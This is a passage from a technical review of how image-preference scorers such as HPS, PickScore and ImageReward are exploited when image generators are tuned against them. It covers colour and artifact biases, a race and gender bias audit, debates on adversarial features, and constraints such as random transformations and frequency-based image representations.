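When a test raises the saturation of ordinary images, lowering it by the same amount serves as a control, because any edit leaves traces that could affect the score. If the score goes up in both cases, the scorer is probably responding to the editing rather than the colour. Repeating the test with prompts that rule out vivid colour, such as a field in fog, shows whether the response depends on the prompt.

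The last step is to have other scorers rate the same pairs. As with held-out scorers, agreement is stronger evidence when the backbones differ, though similar training data can still produce it. If only one scorer's score rises, the response probably comes from that scorer's weights or data.

Published claims about colour often lack such a test. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed ones. They present these as known biases and report no controlled edits. The reddish bias they attribute to HPSv2 also differs from the over-saturation that appeared in several training runs, since a picture can turn redder without becoming more vivid.

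Results in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) give some indirect support for a colour bias in PickScore, but they don't show that the bias is towards purple. The researchers tuned the generator SD3.5-Turbo against several scorers and ran the GenEval object test on the results. The share of objects in the requested colour fell from 0.80 to 0.74 after tuning on PickScore, and hardly changed after tuning on HPSv2 or ImageReward.

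The same two papers conflict on texture. Shen and colleagues attribute some of their failures to PickScore giving smooth images higher scores, while Ba and colleagues found that tuning on PickScore added detail. The two groups used different generators and tuning methods. Scoring blurred and sharpened copies of a few dozen photographs would quickly show which description fits the scorer itself.

### Three causes of a response

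If the test confirms a response, the studio still has to ask what caused it. The scorer may have learned a preference that its annotators held. It may have learned a shortcut, a feature that often occurred in good images in the training data although nobody chose an image because of it. Or it may be extrapolating to images unlike any in its training data.

To tell these apart, the studio can show the edited pairs to people and plot the score against the strength of the edit.

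| Cause | Small edits, within the range of the training images | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Copied taste | Score rises | Mostly the edited image |
| Shortcut | Score rises | Either, about equally often |
| Extrapolation | Score barely changes, then rises beyond the range | The original, once the edit is strong |

A shortcut should also be visible in the training data, if the studio has access to it. Suppose the more saturated image won 60% of all comparisons but only 50% of those between two images from the same generator. Saturated images then probably won more often only because a better generator tended to produce them.

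Causes can mix. Neon grass is probably a copied taste at first and an extrapolation later.

Even a scorer that accurately reproduces its annotators' preferences may reflect the taste of only a modest majority. Shen and colleagues cite annotator agreement of 65.7% on ImageReward's test set and 59.7% on HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2. If all pairs were equally contested, two people would agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share who prefer the more popular image. The two figures would then correspond to splits of about 78 to 22 and 72 to 28. Tuning an image generator with such a scorer can apply the majority's taste to every picture, including those made for the other 28%.

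### Blindness to a fault and a liking for it

Some faults in tuned images, such as extra limbs, may not raise the score at all. If a third arm leaves the score unchanged, tuning neither encourages nor prevents extra arms. If a third arm raises the score, tuning will keep adding them. A separate penalty for extra arms can be weak in the first case, but in the second it must exceed the amount they add to the score.

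Hong and colleagues tested HPS and other scorers on 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had judged one to be clean and the other to contain an artifact. A tied score counts as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Artifact image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
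| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so the HPS result is compatible with chance. Grounding DINO and ORM have similar accuracy, but because they gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. When their scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times out of four. These two scorers therefore don't respond to most of these artifacts and show no sign of rewarding them.

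The aesthetic predictor scored the artifact image higher in 118 of the 202 pairs, and MANIQA did so in 122. Both counts fall outside the range expected by chance, which suggests that both models tend to give higher scores to images with the artifact.

But the pairs differ in more than the artifact. In one published example, for "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", ORM gave the clean image 0.60 and the flawed one 1.0. ORM measures whether an image matches its prompt, so the flawed image may simply have had the better layout. Something other than the artifacts may also have raised the flawed images' scores from the aesthetic predictor and MANIQA. The 53% for HPS could mean that artifacts don't affect its score, or that they do but other differences between the images hide the effect. To find out, someone would have to add an extra arm to a clean image, or remove one from a flawed image,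 and score it again.

ArtifactReward, the detector Hong and colleagues built, has the best result in the table, 80%. They had a language model rewrite a question about artifacts and kept the wording that best fitted about 200 labelled images. They don't describe a separate test set, so the 80% may have been measured partly or wholly on images used to choose the wording. That would make it too high, although choosing a question leaves less room for overfitting than training a network does.

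Better evidence that the detector works on new images comes from EvalAlign, where a vision-language model rates how faithful images are to reality. The small Janus-Pro scored 0.764 untuned, 0.757 after training with HPS alone, and 0.930 after training with HPS and ArtifactReward. Its question also mentions irregular lighting, so part of the gain may be unrelated to limbs.

### An audit for bias

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) optimized images to find exploits, then scored matched images to work out what caused the exploits. They optimized with ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise, for 100 steps on three one-step generators.

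One set of prompts described a man or a woman in an everyday scene, such as eating a pizza. Optimizing for PickScore added 19 percentage points to the share of images of women that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work, and 7 points to the share for men. The visible share of skin also grew 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

In a second experiment, the prompts named an occupation but not a race or gender. The researchers searched for starting noise that made these prompts produce a person of a chosen apparent race, then optimized from there to raise the score. They also ran the optimization in reverse, to lower the score. They classified the people before and after optimization by comparing each image's CLIP embedding with those of photographs of people who had stated their own race. The table gives the percentage of images initially showing Asian, Black and Latino people that the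 classifier labelled White after optimization, averaged over the three groups.

| Scorer | Score raised | Score lowered |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2 | 25.4 |
| ImageReward | 76.1 | 30.4 |
| CLIP | 36.2 | 13.9 |
| PickScore | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 19.9 | 27.4 |
| Baseline without training data | 19.6 | 10.5 |

The reverse search makes this a strong design. If the generators drifted towards White faces whenever someone disturbed their noise, lowering the score would produce the same shift as raising it. With HPS and ImageReward it clearly doesn't. With PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, more images end up labelled White when the score is lowered than when it is raised, so neither shows a pull towards White faces. The baseline is a formula that measures only fine detail, and its figures show that some drift occurs even with a score that has learned nothing about people.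 (The paper describes the baseline's direction in two opposite ways, so its two figures may belong in each other's columns.)

One weakness is that the race classifier is itself a CLIP network. If a scorer gives higher scores to brighter pictures, optimising for it could lighten the whole image and so change the race label. ImageReward reportedly gives higher scores to overexposed images.

The matched images help here because they involve no optimization. Abdel Magid and colleagues took three existing collections in which the pictures in a set differ mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. They fitted the score of each image, separately for each prompt, as

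$$r = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender}) + \text{error},$$

and also ranked the images within each set. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average, even for prompts with words such as "dishonest". VQAScore behaved differently, with White people ranked highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones. The HPS pattern looks like a preference for certain images whatever the text, while VQAScore appears to associate groups of people with particular words.

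Gender effects were largest for occupations. Scorers gave higher scores to images showing the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States. The effect was weaker when the picture included a uniform or a workplace. The matched images sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, but those differences don't easily explain why the racial rankings for HPS and ImageReward were the same across three collections.

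The audit doesn't show which of the three causes is responsible. HPS and ImageReward have different backbones, so a quirk of one image encoder is an unlikely explanation. Both were trained on images generated from prompts in the same public collection, DiffusionDB. If the generators of the time drew White faces better, the scorers could have learned to use White faces as a shortcut for quality, even if the annotators were unbiased. The annotators may just as well have preferred those faces. PickScore's preference for sexualized images seems likely to be copied from users' taste, because its data came from anonymous users choosing between images for their own prompts.

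### When a better image scores lower

Object detectors and prompt-matching scorers sometimes lead a generator to drop its backgrounds. Ba and colleagues offer an explanation for scorers based on CLIP and BLIP. Write $I(v;t)$ for the information that image $v$ and text $t$ share, and $I(v|t)$ for everything else in the image, such as texture and atmosphere. They approximate CLIP's score as

$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}.$$

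If a prompt has 10 units of information, a plain image that shares 6 of them and adds 10 of its own scores $6/\sqrt{160}=0.47$. A rich image that shares 7 and adds 30 scores $7/\sqrt{370}=0.36$, although it expresses more of the prompt. The formula is only an analogy, since CLIP computes the angle between two embeddings and doesn't measure information. But it predicts that extra detail lowers the score, which can be tested.

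To test this, Ba and colleagues had a language model enrich 360,000 prompts from the Pick-a-Pic data, then made new images from the enriched prompts. They measured how often each scorer rated the new image above the one a user had previously preferred. In a second comparison, they used SD3.5-Turbo to make images from both the original and the enriched prompts.

| Scorer | Refined image above earlier favourite | Mean score, basic prompts | Mean score, refined prompts |
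|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.8% | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP matching score | 58.3% | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 58.0% | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPSv2 | 71.6% | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 75.4% | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 77.8% | 6.555 | 6.780 |

The second comparison is cleaner because the generator stays the same. The refined images averaged lower on every scorer that takes the prompt as input, and higher on the one that doesn't. The drop is clear for CLIP and BLIP, smaller for ImageReward, and tiny for HPSv2 and PickScore.

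A lower score isn't always a mistake, either. Ba and colleagues ranked the refined images best by construction, without asking people about each pair. Someone who asks for a dog and gets a dog among lanterns in a misty forest may find the picture beautiful but not what they wanted.

Their own scorer may have learned a shortcut from this ranking. Trained on such images, it put the refined one first in 100% of test pairs. On pairs of older images, it matched users' choices only 65% of the time, against 75% for PickScore. This gap suggests that it detects refined images by some telltale sign, perhaps the look of the newer generators that made them. A companion scorer trained on the same ranking did learn something useful, as people preferred images tuned on it to untuned ones in 71% of comparisons.

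### Whether adversarial patterns are real features

The fine grain that some gradient methods add to an image is harder to name than colour or background. Researchers disagree about what such patterns reveal, a debate that started with image classifiers.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, hold that the patterns carry real information about the label. They treat a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, labelled $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho>0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker may make,

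$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma>0.$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both robust and non-robust features, so a classifier will rely as readily on fine patterns that people can't see as on ears and tails.

In their main experiment, they altered each training image slightly until a classifier gave it a different label, then treated that label as correct. To a person, the resulting data looked mislabelled throughout. When the new labels were chosen at random, a new classifier trained on this data still reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

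Gabriel Goh objected in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that the small changes might also add faint traces of ordinary, visible features. But in a second version of the data, Ilyas and colleagues gave every image of a class the same wrong label, so visible features pointed consistently to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, which leaked visible features can't explain.

Some patterns do appear to be plain errors of one network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that didn't fool other networks, and a classifier trained on them learned little about real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard for real features, that a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and concludes that the features behind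 adversarial examples don't meet it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another mechanism, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and small changes to some can add up to a large change in another. In their experiments, altering superposition in toy models changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition in both toy models and a ResNet18.

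Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned the dispute into a measurement. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random weights and compared the copies' average output $\tilde f$ before and after an attack on the original:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\mathrm{src}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)}{\text{typical distance between clean images of the two classes}}.$$

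$JS$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance between two sets of class probabilities. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had really changed class, so the attack used something that all of them had learned from the data. A value near 0 means the attack used a quirk of one network. Very weak attacks often used such quirks, while stronger ones mostly used features learned from the data.

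A test that needs less compute gave similar results. Under random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes like those used in training, ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label 95% of the time. Images built to fool only one network kept it 4% of the time and returned to their original label 86% of the time.

A studio could do the same with grain from a tuned generator by adding it to ordinary images and rescoring them with other copies of the scorer. If only one copy's score rises, the grain exploits a quirk of that copy. If every copy's score rises, the grain may be a shortcut in the data or a quirk the copies share. Developers usually fine-tune preference scorers from a ready-made backbone, so copies that start from the same CLIP weights can share CLIP's quirks. The test therefore needs copies with separately trained backbones, which are expensive.

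### Whether feature visualizations can be trusted

Feature visualization, though seemingly more direct, may miss some of what a scorer responds to. Its image priors steer the search away from fine patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues argue that this hides features the network uses. A visualization of a scorer could look like a pleasant landscape and leave out the fine grain that a tuned generator will find.

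Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) identified a different problem in *Don't trust your eyes*. A visualization may have little to do with how the network processes natural images. They first showed that this is possible by adding a small circuit to a classifier. The circuit checks whether the input is a natural image or a synthetic visualization and sends each kind down a different path. A unit that responded to feathers in photographs could then produce a visualization of a doughnut. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

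Nobody is likely to put such a circuit into a preference scorer, so their check on an unmodified network, Inception-V1, matters more here. They visualized the units for whole classes and compared, layer by layer, the activity each visualization caused with the activity caused by photographs of the class. In the first two thirds of the network, the activity from a cat visualization resembled the activity from cat photographs about as much as the activity from a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza would. The similarity increased only in the last third. They recommend using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it.

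Newer methods are meant to close this gap. *VITAL* (2025) matches its visualizations to the statistics of real images. In one example, a classifier gives real tiger photographs an average of 86% for "tiger" and 14% for "tiger cat", and gives the VITAL visualization nearly the same figures. An older method's visualization gets 58% for "tiger" and 16% for "apiary". However, matching the final outputs is easier than matching the layers in between. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that a visualization may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious feature, so a method that keeps images natural can hide the features an exploit hunter is looking for.

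Another option is a scorer with readable parts. Liu and Wagemans (2026), in *From Concepts to Judgments*, teach a model visual concepts such as the rule of thirds from about 100 example images each, then predict the aesthetic score as a weighted sum of those concepts, with weights anyone can read. To improve accuracy, they add a correction computed from the full image embedding. A generator tuned on the total score could raise the correction without changing the weighted sum, so the studio should plot the two separately.

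### How much one exploit can prove

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a function's highest and lowest points reveal little about the rest of it. For example, three scorers might respond only to saturation, on a scale from 0 (grey) to 1 (neon), and all give grey images a score of 0 and neon images a score of 1. In between, the first scorer's score rises steadily, the second's stays at 0 until saturation reaches 0.9 and then shoots up, and the third's jumps almost to 1 as soon as there is any colour. A search for the best and worst images would return the same two pictures with the same scores for all three scorers, but a meadow with saturation 0.5 would score 0.5, 0 or nearly 1, depending on the scorer.

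If the studio knows only the extremes, its safest guess for the meadow's score is 0.5, which can be wrong by half the full range. The proof shows that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the extremes guarantees a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint. Knowing a limit on how steeply the score can change helps only if that limit is small. A real scorer may well be smoother than the worst case, but the studio can't tell that from the neon image.

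If a neon meadow outscores a photograph that people agree is better, the scorer has ranked that pair wrongly, but the pair alone doesn't show which feature is responsible or how the scorer treats ordinary meadows. Finding the same exploit on many prompts, or in different kinds of generators, is good evidence that the fault lies in the scorer and not in one training run. Saved checkpoints provide further evidence because they give scores for images between the ordinary meadow and the neon one, although other features also change from one checkpoint to the next.

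The studio can measure how the score changes with saturation alone only by editing the saturation of ordinary images, and the result affects what it should do. If the score is flat across ordinary meadows and climbs only beyond that range, the studio can keep the scorer as long as something keeps the generator's images within the range. If the score rises from the start and people don't prefer the more saturated images, every step of tuning will push the colour further, and the scorer needs correcting.

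## Constraining the image: frequency, scale and random transformations

People who make feature visualizations also need to keep their search among ordinary pictures, and they do much of this with simple rules about the image that require no second network. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains the main rules, and later researchers applied them to CLIP and similar scorers. The rules work well against fine noise but do little about neon grass, and a few may make such exploits worse.

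### Why gradient ascent on pixels produces noise

When Olah and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent from random pixels, the image filled with fine, meaningless patterns, even when they set the step size carefully. Running the optimization longer usually also brings out some of what the network detects in real pictures, but the fine patterns still dominate.

"Feature Visualization" doesn't claim to fully explain the high-frequency patterns, but it attributes them partly to layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network. Suppose such a layer computes one output from pixels 1 to 3, the next from pixels 3 to 5, and the next from pixels 5 to 7. Pixel 3 contributes to two outputs and pixel 4 to only one. If all pixels affect their outputs equally, the gradient at pixel 3 is twice the gradient at pixel 4, and the alternation continues along the row. In two dimensions the ratio can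 reach four. The gradient therefore contains a regular grid unrelated to the picture, and each optimization step adds a little more of that grid to the image.

Fine patterns are also far more numerous than coarse ones. One colour channel of a 224 × 224 image is a sum of 50,176 waves, and only one in 64 is coarse enough to remain after the image is shrunk to 28 × 28. A search that moves equally easily in every direction can therefore change mostly fine detail. Coarse waves dominate in photographs, however, because a wave's power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is its frequency.

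### Penalties, random movement and a different basis

The most direct remedy is to penalize fine detail. Total variation, a common penalty, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}| .$$

Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. A blur multiplies the strength $\hat x_f$ of each wave by a factor $b_f<1$, which is smaller for finer waves. This is the same as one gradient step on the penalty $\tfrac12(1-b_f)|\hat x_f|^2$. Both methods also weaken edges, which real pictures have. Olah and colleagues mention the bilateral filter as a partial fix, since it blurs an image while preserving its edges.

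Another remedy is to transform the image slightly at random before each step, so that the search in effect maximizes the average score over many small transformations $T$, $\mathbb{E}_T[r(T(x))]$. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, resize it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. Stripes that repeat every two pixels show why this works. A one-pixel shift swaps their light and dark bands, so if the score responds linearly to faint stripes, their effects in the two positions cancel. A wave 100 pixels long keeps more than 99.9% of its effect when averaged over the same two positions. The argument fails for a network that responds to stripes regardless of their position.

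The last method stores the image as waves instead of pixels. It adjusts one number $a_f$ for each wave of frequency $f$ and sets $\hat x_f = a_f/f$, which roughly matches the balance between coarse and fine waves in photographs. By the chain rule, this divides the gradient for $a_f$ by $f$, and converting back to the image divides the change by $f$ again. With plain gradient ascent, a wave ten times finer therefore grows a hundred times more slowly. Olah and colleagues similarly separate the colour channels, because they are correlated in real images.

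Unlike a penalty, the new basis does not change which image scores highest. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to different results. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient consistently points towards them, so the new basis may become less effective at preventing them in a long search.

### Random views in front of CLIP and BLIP-2

Random transformations became standard in the first programs that made pictures by raising a CLIP score. *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022) averages the score over many cropped, flipped, recoloured and noisy copies of the image, mainly to steady the gradient. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) instead used random transformations in *FuseDream* because plain CLIP is easy to attack, even through a generator. They started from a generated dog and searched the generator's inputs for an image that matched "A photo of a cat". The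 plain CLIP score rose, but the dog only changed colour slightly. When they averaged the score over random transformations, the dog soon became a white cat, and the plain score rose by about as much.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Referee Can Play*, measured the effect of random alterations on BLIP-2, a vision-language model. They searched for images through Stable Diffusion's decoder, with and without 30 randomly altered copies at each step, and computed BLIP-2's losses for a few finished images. A high matching loss means BLIP-2 rates the image and prompt as a poor match, and a high captioning loss means it predicts the prompt poorly from the image.

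| Search | Matching loss, image as it is | Matching loss, altered copies | Captioning loss, image as it is | Captioning loss, altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered copies | 0.002 | 5.65 | 3.28 | 4.66 |
| 30 altered copies | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 3.08 | 3.30 |

The images from the plain search no longer matched the prompt after slight alterations. More surprisingly, the search with altered copies also did better on the unaltered image, so the noise was not the best available image by BLIP-2's score. The plain search probably got stuck at the noise, and averaging over altered copies made the loss smoother and easier to minimize.

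Liu and colleagues kept small geometric distortions, colour changes, erased patches and noise as random transformations, but dropped flips and crops because these visibly harmed the images. A flip turns "left of the toaster" into "right of the toaster", and a crop can remove the toaster. A studio that uses an object detector as its scorer should leave out flips and crops for the same reason.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

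*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) combines random transformations with a different way of storing the image, and produces recognisable pictures from CLIP without a generator. The method has four parts.

1. They store the image as a stack of layers $P_r$, from a single pixel (1 × 1) up to full resolution (224 × 224). They enlarge every layer to full size, add the layers together and squeeze the sum into the range of valid pixel values:

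$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

2. They make 32 copies of the image, shift each by up to 56 pixels in each direction and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. To avoid empty borders, they actually build a 336 × 336 image and cut a 224 × 224 window from it.
3. They compute the cosine similarity between each copy and the prompt with three CLIP models, and average the gradients.
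4. They update all layers at once, repeat this for 100 steps and keep the central window.

The coarser layers amplify changes that many neighboring pixels share. To estimate this effect, we can ignore the tanh and assume that resizing copies each value across the block of pixels it covers. If a brighter picture would score higher, every pixel has some small gradient $g$. With step size $\eta$, the finest layer brightens each pixel by $\eta g$. A value in the 28 × 28 layer covers 64 pixels and sums their gradients, so it adds $64\,\eta g$ to each. The single value in the coarsest layer adds $50{,}176\,\eta g$. If the gradient instead alternates between $+g$ and $-g$ in a chessboard pattern, it cancels within those blocks and only the finest layer contributes.

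Like Olah and colleagues' wave basis, the layers therefore speed up coarse changes without preventing fine ones. The finest layer alone can still produce any pattern. Stopping after 100 steps is probably part of the constraint, but Fort and Whitaker don't report what happens in much longer runs. They also say they lack a full theory of why the method works.

The finished image they analyse has a power spectrum close to $1/f^2$, as photographs do. This is good evidence that the method suppresses fine noise, but weak evidence of image quality. Randomly shifting each of the waves that make up a picture leaves its spectrum unchanged but makes it unrecognisable, and a meadow in neon colours could also have a natural spectrum.

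Fort and Whitaker also tried optimizing pixels directly, without the layers, which produced noise. Adding random transformations and all three CLIP models gave the image some structure, but it remained incoherent. Only the full method, with the layers, gave a natural-looking picture. They add that the layers aren't enough without the transformations, and that the extra CLIP models help only marginally. The comparison consists of one image per setting, with no ratings by people.

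Another experiment suggests that the layers are not always necessary. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports interpretable images from an ordinary CLIP model, using 32 altered copies of the image and no layers. These images had more high-frequency noise than those from CLIP models trained to resist attacks. The experiment ran for 1,000 steps and used colour changes, shifts and erased patches, whereas Fort and Whitaker used only shifts and noise. The wider range of transformations may have partly made up for the missing layers.

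Smooth images can still contain exploits. CLIP gives high scores to pictures with the prompt written on them, so Fort and Whitaker had to subtract the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", with a weight of 0.3 or 0.6, to keep text out of the images. The letters were large enough to pass every constraint on frequency. When Liu and colleagues used BLIP-2, their images also often included the prompt as text. Subtracting a phrase is easy, but it only works for an exploit that someone has already noticed and can describe. It would also penalize text that the user asked for, such as a shop sign.

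Fort and Whitaker also subtracted "multiple exposure" to stop several images from piling up in one picture. Their large shifts may contribute to the piling up. With windows of 224 pixels in a 336-pixel image, only the central 112 × 112 pixels, a ninth of the area, appear in every window. A subject near the edge is missing from some of the copies, so a central subject or several repeated ones get a higher average score. Shifts of only a few pixels would allow more varied composition.

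### Searching the coarse part of the starting noise

A studio can apply a similar idea to a generator's starting noise, though it can't simply change the basis of the picture, because the generator doesn't store it as pixels or layers. Spectral Evolution Search, the gradient-free method of Ye and colleagues, splits the noise into coarse and fine parts with a wavelet transform, which separates detail by scale while keeping track of its location. The method freezes the fine part and searches only the coarse one. With the default four levels, this leaves 1/256 as many numbers to search.

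The search draws a batch of coarse parts from a Gaussian distribution, generates and scores the images, and keeps the best few. It then moves the distribution's mean and spread towards those of the best candidates and repeats this until it has scored 200 images.

Ye and colleagues justify the restriction by arguing that a denoiser can preserve a wave only once the wave stands out from the noise. Fine waves are weak in images, so they stand out late, when the denoiser has already removed most of the difference made by changing the starting noise. Ye and colleagues predict that the effect of a change falls with its frequency $f$ as $f^{-\beta/2}$, and estimate $\beta\approx1.29$ for the compressed images used by SDXL, an open generator. Making a change ten times finer therefore reduces its effect by a factor of about 4.4. Their measurements on 100 prompts follow the predicted decline.

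The table gives the average score when each scorer in turn was the target.

| Target | SDXL, no search | SDXL, best of 200 | SDXL, coarse search | FLUX.1-dev, no search | FLUX.1-dev, best of 200 | FLUX.1-dev, coarse search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32.07 | 43.30 | 43.53 | 33.26 | 39.50 | 40.18 |
| PickScore | 21.16 | 23.77 | 23.97 | 22.00 | 23.17 | 23.35 |
| HPSv2 | 27.34 | 30.86 | 31.45 | 28.08 | 30.10 | 30.68 |
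| ImageReward | −0.14 | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.02 | 1.67 | 1.79 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.22 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.19 | 6.80 | 7.03 |

The coarse search scores highest in every comparison, but best-of-200 selection already achieves most of the gain, about 93% for PickScore on SDXL. Ye and colleagues report that best-of-$n$ selection levels off soon after 200 images, while the coarse search keeps improving up to 1,000.

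They say that freezing the fine part prevents reward hacking because it blocks high-frequency exploits. Their ablation gives some reason to doubt this. On SDXL with the aesthetic predictor, searching only the coarse part reached 6.49, compared with 5.84 for only the fine part and 5.96 for all frequencies. Within 200 images, the fine part offered little to exploit, so freezing it mainly made the search more efficient. Testing the claim would require running the search to the same score with and without the fine part frozen, then comparing the images.

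Freezing fine noise also doesn't necessarily constrain fine detail in the picture, because a coarse change in the noise can produce any texture the generator can make. *MIRA* (2025) shows that tiny changes to the starting noise can lead to markedly different images, and proves that keeping the noise close to its starting point doesn't guarantee that the image stays close to the original.

The search can still change the composition freely. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues had a vision-language model score pictures in the role of a scientific researcher who wants a clean background, and the search removed the background clutter, as intended. With an object detector as the scorer, the same search could also remove background details that a picture needed.

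### Random views while tuning the weights

A studio that tunes the generator itself can randomly transform each image before scoring it. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test in which people judge images from the same generator tuned with and without these transformations. The closest work optimizes single images. For example, *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) scores random crops while optimizing a diffusion model's inputs for one image.

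The extra computation is one reason for the gap. In *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) decided against averaging over altered copies when they trained a generator, because every copy needs another pass through the scorer. But Olah and colleagues apply only one random transformation per step and average over successive steps. A studio could do the same with almost no extra computation. With Flow-GRPO, it should apply the same transformation to all images in a group. Otherwise an image could score higher because of its transformation rather than its quality, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would magnify that error when the images are nearly equal in quality.

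Some evidence suggests that scoring a compressed image helps during weight tuning. *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* (2024) trained a generator on ImageReward's gradient, which produced high-frequency noise. The noise disappeared when the generator was trained instead on the gradient of a second scorer, which had learned to imitate ImageReward on compressed images. Compression may have removed the detail that the exploit needed, but the second scorer is also a different network with different flaws, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

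Random views should help most with methods that use the scorer's gradient, such as ReFL and DRaFT, since these tend to add grain. But reinforcement learning can also produce texture faults. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) shows severe horizontal and vertical stripes in images from a generator tuned with DanceGRPO. Small shifts would not remove the stripes, and a blur would remove only narrow ones.

### Colour, writing and empty backgrounds

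Over-saturation is the coarsest kind of change, because it can affect the whole picture equally. In Wang and colleagues' FLUX.1-dev run on HPSv2, it became severe around step 160. Luo and colleagues constrained their generator in other ways and still got over-saturated images whenever they used a single scorer. Storing an image in layers would probably make over-saturation appear sooner, since overall colour changes fastest in the coarsest layer.

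Randomly changing the colours before scoring doesn't solve this either. If the score $r(s)$ rises with saturation $s$ at every level, then the average of $r(s+\delta)$ over random changes $\delta$ rises with $s$ too. Setting every image to the same average saturation before scoring would remove the incentive to raise it, because the score would no longer depend on that average. But the scorer could then no longer distinguish a foggy field from a vivid one, and nothing would stop the colours from drifting for other reasons.

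In *GDRO* (2026), a generator tuned with Flow-GRPO to write legible text made the words bigger, bolder and straighter, while other parts of the scene shrank or vanished. *GRPO-Guard* describes text spreading over the image as training went on. Random views would probably encourage this too, since big, bold words stay legible after blurring, shifting or resizing.

A penalty on fine detail can also favour an exploit. *GDRO* shows that tuning on GenEval turned pictures into flat drawings with plain backgrounds and badly proportioned objects. A plain background has zero total variation, so a total variation penalty would push the generator in the same direction as the scorer. It would also remove wanted detail along with the noise, such as the blades of grass in the studio's meadow.

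Vivid colour, big letters and bare backgrounds occur in good photographs and posters, so a rule about images in general can't exclude them. A constraint against them has to depend on the prompt and on what the generator would have made before tuning.

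## Keeping the generator close to where it started

The untuned generator can provide such a constraint. It rarely produces neon grass for the prompt "a field in fog", but very often produces vivid colour for "a coral reef". Developers keep a tuned generator close to the untuned one in several ways.

| Method | What it limits | What sets its strength | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Difference between the two networks' predictions | Weight $\beta$ | Preserves the reference model's mistakes too |
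| Early stopping | Number of updates | Stopping point | Offers only the points that training passed through |
| Small adapter | Directions in which the weights can move | Rank | Simple exploits need few directions |
| Noise penalty | How unusual the starting noise is | Weight $\gamma$ | Ordinary noise can still give a strange picture |
| Data anchor | Error on real or preferred images | Weight $\alpha$ | Puts little pressure on images absent from the data |

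### What a KL penalty measures in practice

The KL term in the tuning objective compares distributions of finished images, and nobody can compute it exactly for a diffusion model. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, proved that it is never larger than a sum over the denoising steps:

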